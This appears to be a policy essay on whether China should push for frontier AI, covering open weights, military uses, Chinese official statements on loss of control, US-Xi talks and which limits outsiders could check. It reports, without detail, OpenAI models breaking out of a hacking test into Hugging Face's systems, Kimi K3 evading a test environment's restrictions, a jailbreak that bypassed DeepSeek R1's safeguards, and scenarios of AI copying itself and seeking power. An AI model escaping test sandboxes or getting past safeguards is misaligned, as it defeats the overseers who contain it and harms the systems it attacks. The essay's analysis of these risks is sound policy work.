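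American policy may not depend on how close China really is. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, when prominent estimates still put China two or three years behind. If politicians cite the race regardless of the gap, a Chinese frontier push would strengthen an existing argument without changing many minds. A Chinese model that took first place on several tests and stayed there would probably have a larger effect, because American policymakers have never faced one.

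### Would Chinese laboratories keep publishing their best models?

Anthropic said in May that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open release. Alibaba has since kept Qwen4-Max closed, but Moonshot has published the weights of both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

A frontier push would give Chinese developers more reason to keep their best models closed. A developer that is behind loses little by publishing its models, because customers who want the best model would buy an American one anyway. A developer with one of the best models in the world could charge for it, and would have higher training costs to recover. Alibaba can sell access through its own cloud service, while Moonshot is short of chips and benefits more when other companies run its models. Large cloud companies would therefore probably be the first to stop publishing their best models, and start-ups would follow if they got enough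 chips to serve customers themselves. Beijing could override these choices by limiting foreign access.

Publishing matters for safety because an American company can restrict a dangerous ability only until someone publishes a similar model. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, so defenders have roughly that long to fix the weaknesses that a new American model can find. Anthropic says that with early access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a frontier push cut the lag to two months and the models stayed open, defenders would lose at least half of the time they now have.

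Safeguards wouldn't make up for it, because users can remove them from a model they've downloaded. Some Chinese models also had weak safeguards to begin with. American government testers found that a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

K3's size is a modest barrier to running it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, so it would need at least ten H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Hobbyists can't run it at home, but a criminal group could rent ten chips for perhaps $30 an hour.

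Withholding a model also has drawbacks. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that it delays only people who have no other way to get the same ability. States and organised criminals can steal a model, distil one or use a foreign substitute, while a volunteer who maintains a small software project usually can't. In Commey's example, capable attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43 years. After a year, 39 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would still lack one, so publishing on the first day would help a larger share of defenders than of capable attackers. But it would help casual criminals most of all, because almost none of them could get the ability another way. Commey chose these rates for illustration and doesn't conclude that publishing is better.

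A company can also let defenders use a model before publishing it. With the same attackers, and defenders who need three months on average to put protections in place, a three-month head start is enough 57 per cent of the time and a six-month one 74 per cent. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, which could have given defenders a head start if they had access in the meantime. Such delays would preserve much of the benefit of open models, but they are hardest to sustain for a company that fears a rival will publish first.

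If Chinese labs closed their models, the Chinese state could still get access to them, but foreign testers could no longer run the weights on their own machines, which has been the best way to find out how capable Chinese models are.

### What do China's armed forces want from AI?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) hopes to use AI to catch up with and eventually surpass the American armed forces, a process its strategists call "intelligentization". Anthropic says the PLA is already buying commercial Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. Anthropic doesn't say how well these systems work, and buying them doesn't mean the PLA would rely on them in a war.

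These purchases suggest that the PLA can use models some months behind the frontier. How much it would gain from better ones depends on the task. The following is a rough judgement, since the PLA doesn't publish its requirements:

| Military use | What limits it most | Would a frontier model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | Number of drones, batteries and radio links | A little, since drones need small models |
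| Supply and intelligence analysis | Secure data and reliable answers | Somewhat, but an open-weight model may be enough |
| Hacking | Finding and combining unknown weaknesses | A great deal |
| Advice to commanders | Errors and the time to check them | Only if it is also more reliable |
| Weapons research | Experiments and factories | Possibly a great deal in the long run |

Hacking is the clearest reason for China to push toward the frontier, because American models still had a large advantage there in July 2026. Anthropic argues that a state could put a new ability of this kind into use within weeks. That is plausible for software but not for drones or missiles, which have to be manufactured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military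 dominance.

Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because fear alone can be dangerous. If AI made submarines and mobile missiles much easier to find, a country could worry that an enemy would destroy its nuclear weapons before it could use them. It might then put those weapons on higher alert, even if the enemy's ability was weaker than it seemed. A secret frontier programme could cause that fear more easily than a published model, which the other side can test.

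### Could a frontier push be a mistake for China?

Ding thinks the contest depends less on who invents a technology than on who uses it most widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares past industrial revolutions. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more from new machinery because it had trained many more ordinary mechanical engineers to use it. Japan later led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American companies spread computers more widely through the economy. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them.

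If he is right, a frontier push would put scarce chips and engineers to worse use. Suppose 30 per cent of workers use AI and it saves each of them 10 per cent of their working time. The country then saves 3 per cent of its working time. A better model might save each user 12 per cent, but if the shortage of chips cut use to 20 per cent of workers, the total would fall to 2.4 per cent. Beijing's AI Plus programme follows much the same logic. Even Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and more effectively.

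One good objection is that some uses need a minimum level of ability, so progress at the frontier has to come before adoption. A company won't hand its accounts to an agent that makes serious mistakes every day, however cheap it is. The more important objection is that AI systems might learn to do the research for their own successors, which neither electricity nor the computer could do. A small lead could then grow quickly, and a country that had concentrated on spreading last year's models might not be able to catch up. Zhipu's work so far is only an early form of automated AI research.

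The size of the push also matters. DeepSeek's planned data centre would leave most Chinese-made chips for other uses. A national project like the one in *AI 2027*, which takes most of the country's new chips, would be a much larger bet against Ding's reading of history.

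## Would it make an agreement on AI limits harder?

A Chinese frontier push would probably give both governments more reason to want an agreement but less reason to trust one. Chinese officials already accept that people could lose control of advanced AI, and the Communist Party's main journal has warned that this could threaten human survival. But both they and President Trump still refuse to slow down. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and set up a channel for incidents, but neither had announced a limit on its own development.

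### What Chinese authorities say about losing control

The Cyberspace Administration of China first described the risk of losing control of AI in September 2024, in its AI safety framework. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the regulator could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The 2025 edition added a principle of preventing loss of control and a warning that the danger could follow "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", as a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026) translates it. The 2026 edition, published on 14 September, adds that AI is getting better at acting on people's behalf, working in the physical world and deceiving.

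The framework is guidance, but officials are turning some of these concerns into requirements. A May 2026 policy requires companies that make AI agents to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour, and leaves the final decision to users. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

When Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). He also wanted AI development to be "both fast and steady", according to a commentary published on the *Qiushi* website two days later. In the same speech, he opposed placing one country's security above that of others, which the Wall Street Journal interpreted as a criticism of American chip controls.

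Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September with different priorities. He put the threat to social stability from deepfakes and influence campaigns first, and cyberthreats second. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that he did not mention human extinction. He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

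The strongest warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, under the name Qing Yuan. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there could even be major risks "threatening human survival" (威胁人类生存). According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The warning is one sentence long and follows longer passages on deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and autonomous weapons.

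These statements carry very different amounts of authority:

| Statement | What it covers | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, 2024 to 2026 | AI seeking power and competing with people for control | Official guidance from the regulator |
| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Agents that behave improperly | Government policy with duties for developers |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | AI must stay under human control | The highest, but in general terms |
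| Chen's essay, September 2026 | Social stability, cyberthreats, Party rule | A minister writing about his own field |
| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | A possible threat to human survival | A leading Party journal, but not a policy decision |

Matt Sheehan calls the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. An expert commentary on the 2025 framework, published on the regulator's website, had already mentioned risks to human survival.

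Later articles give some idea of which phrases have become official language. The *Qiushi* article repeats Xi's sentence about human control almost word for word. Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, also quotes it in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable system of AI development"), a People's Daily article of 1 December. Zhang lists loss of control among the risks but does not mention human survival. One article by a provincial official is weak evidence, but it fits the view that the November warning has not become the Party line.

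*Qiushi*'s own tone changed during the year. On 15 July, in *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a tool of humans"), its commentator Wen Ping (2026) called AI an extension of human intellect and worried mainly that people would defer to algorithms. Yang Jianlei wrote nearly the same sentence in a June essay, published on the journal's website as part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), and denied that AI is a mysterious "digital life".

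In mid-July, OpenAI models broke out of a hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong Yan (2026) compared the OpenAI models to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers. He wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. He blamed America's market-led approach and said the answer was faster governance, not refusing to develop AI. The attack probably contributed to the change of tone, though the authors may simply have disagreed.

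### Why China rejected the calls to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to moderate the pace of frontier development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Chinese state media replied within two days. China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

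Amodei had made that reply easy by writing in the same essay that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" and that Washington should keep its chip controls. China would have had to accept a slower pace while America kept restricting its access to chips. But the objection doesn't depend on his motives. The table assumes that Chinese models are seven months behind and that both countries' models improve by 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which makes the gap about 9 points.

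| Arrangement | Gap after a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | America leads by 9 points |
| Both stop for a year | America leads by 9 points |
| Both improve at half the speed | America leads by 9 points, now worth 14 months of progress |
| Only America stops | China leads by 6 points |
| Both may advance only to today's American level | No gap after seven months |

A joint pause therefore preserves the American lead, and a joint slowdown lengthens it in months. American companies could also use the time to install more chips. A common ceiling would answer this objection better, because China could still catch up, but it would also have to cover the models companies keep private. The figures in the last two rows are too favorable to China, because its developers would probably improve more slowly without new American models to learn from.

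Some Chinese engineers also see less urgency. They told the Wall Street Journal that AI is still too immature for an existential threat to be near. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks people in American labs may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced.

Another reason is confidence in the state. An interviewee in a New York Times report, relayed by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, asks how anyone could persuade the Party that something living in a computer is a threat when the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity. Cutting the power is a weak defence against an AI that has copied itself to servers abroad, which is close to the scenario in China's own framework.

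Some Chinese experts disagree with the official position. In January Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told People's Daily (2026) that it would be better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush. He doubted that today's method of training models on human feedback would work for superintelligence, and called for an international body with real powers. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview in English under the words "Better slow than sorry". But Zeng placed particular responsibility on the developed countries with the most advanced technology, so by his argument America would have to do more than China.

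Beijing's objections are to American terms and would not necessarily apply to every limit. But it has not publicly offered a common ceiling or any other limit on capability in return, and the *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down. Qing Yuan proposes starting with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. China already offers help of this kind, including an AI weather-warning system that it wants to bring to 30 countries.

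### From Washington to Shenzhen

In 2026, Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the Washington summit they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

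Trump ruled out a slowdown at the same time. He said America was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was leading by at least a year and perhaps two, and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. China had turned down the American companies' idea because it was behind, so both governments had rejected it within two weeks.

The Shenzhen meeting took place on 19 November, the day America's rule on rented chips took effect. Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports.

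The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the Chinese account, both sides also promised to cooperate more on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

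| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A channel for incidents, a dialogue in November and the term "super intelligence" | The same channel and dialogue, but the term "artificial intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, limits on AI | "Joint guardrails" | More communication and cooperation on safety risks |
| Shenzhen, military use | Humans involved in decisions, no autonomous major actions | AI in general should stay under human control |

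The accounts don't contradict each other, but only the American one, from Bessent, contains anything that could limit military action. China may have agreed to it in private. That would not be a reversal, since its representatives at the United Nations have called for caution in military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, according to Mint's *Can AI replicate, grow powerful and become a threat to human race?* Even if Bessent's account is right, someone still has to decide which military actions are "major".

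As of early December, neither government seems to have published a text of the guardrails or an account of the dialogue planned for November. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In his 1 December article, Zhang calls for countries to cooperate on risk assessment, safety testing and emergency response, but he does not speak for the negotiators.

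### Would a China near the frontier be easier to deal with?

Dangers are harder to dismiss when they appear in a country's own models. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to CNA. Until then, Chinese commentators could describe such incidents as an American problem. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems.

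A stronger China would also have more bargaining power. Suppose Washington wanted to pause AI development for six months to make a dangerous new ability safe. With a seven-month lead, America could do this alone and still be ahead at the end. With a two-month lead, it would probably fall behind during the pause, so it would need China to agree to pause too. Trump believes the lead is one to two years, which gives him little reason to seek China's agreement, but he might change his mind if the lead shrank and he couldn't deny it.

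China's main objection would also weaken, because a pause that kept it two months behind would disadvantage it much less than one that kept it seven months behind.

A country with a chance of leading in AI gives up more by stopping than one that expects to follow. Zhipu has set aside about $3 billion for recursive self-improvement, the research that a safety agreement would be most likely to restrict. According to Mint, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared the same research. DeepSeek's investors put in money because they expect AGI or state support, and a limit on capability would threaten the prospect of AGI.

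Cheating also brings a bigger advantage when the gap is small. A hidden project that gains three months would put a country that is two months behind into the lead, but would make little difference to one that is seven months behind. Each side would then need stricter checks on the other, and those checks would expose more military and commercial secrets. This is the best reason to think a frontier push would make an agreement harder, because wanting a deal more does not by itself make cheating easier to detect.

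China would have one advantage in keeping an agreement, because Beijing can make private companies wait. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules. But that does not show Beijing would do the same for a limit it had promised to Washington.

### How Chinese laboratories test for danger

Chinese rules require a lot of testing, but much of it concerns content. Companies check that a chatbot avoids illegal and politically harmful answers, register their models with the authorities and label what AI has generated. These checks are little help in judging whether a model can hack a power grid or evade its supervisors. China's emerging system also uses security assessments and outside testing, but Beijing, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed permanent independent monitors inside companies.

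Among the companies, Zhipu has made the largest safety promises. In July, Tang Jie announced "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research on how AI reaches its decisions, according to Mint. Zhipu's September fundraising left only about $2 billion for everything except self-improvement, so the company would probably need new money to spend billions on this research. Zhipu did delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, which is better evidence of caution than a promise because the company had to give something up.

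Other companies have shown less. Moonshot did not comment on K3's behaviour in the British test, and the dangers of AGI reportedly never came up at DeepSeek's meeting with investors. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety at Tsinghua University, says the industry often ignores such discussions and focuses on capability. Zilan Qian thinks Chinese researchers lack the American habit of assessing a model's effects on society. As a result, some of the most detailed public evidence of dangerous abilities in Chinese models comes from British and American government testers.

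Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. In April 2026, a group including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Tsinghua's Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met in London. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research reports that they signed a joint statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that within a year, non-state actors with limited skills could have some of the hacking methods that states use. Such actors threaten both sides, so an agreement against them would not require either side to give up its place in the race.

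### Which limits could outsiders check?

The table gives a rough judgement of what each country could see without inspectors inside the other's laboratories.

| Possible limit | What outsiders could see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous models' weights private | Publication, almost at once | Theft and private sales |
| Reporting serious incidents | Attacks on outside victims | Accidents inside a laboratory |
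| Testing models before release | Whether published weights pass the same tests | Unreleased models |
| Capping the size of training runs | Large data centres, power lines, chip orders | What the chips are doing |
| Restricting automated AI research | Very little | Almost all of it |
| Human approval for military action | Very little | A software change made in minutes |

Of the possible limits, a cap on the size of training runs would affect the race most directly. If the cap were 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the final run of DeepSeek's V4, a run at the cap would occupy 100,000 H800 chips for 45 days, by the earlier estimate. A site that large is hard to hide, but from outside, a site serving customers looks much like one training a model over the cap. A developer could also use a smaller site, running 10,000 chips for 450 days.

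The cap would also weaken with time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as assumed earlier, then after two years a run at the limit would match one that needed nine times as much compute when the cap was set. Negotiators would have to lower the cap regularly, and each time they would argue again about whose advantage it preserved.

Reporting incidents and testing models are easier places to start. Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents is an example of what cooperation could look like. The company used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after more restricted American models proved less useful. A shared channel could carry technical warnings about such attacks without revealing how either side trains its models.

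Britain and America can now test most Chinese models without Beijing's help, but Chinese testers can't do the same with Claude or GPT-6 Astra. If Chinese companies closed their best models, Beijing could offer access to them in exchange for access to American ones. But that trade would require Trump to open up the technology he said in September he wanted to keep closed.
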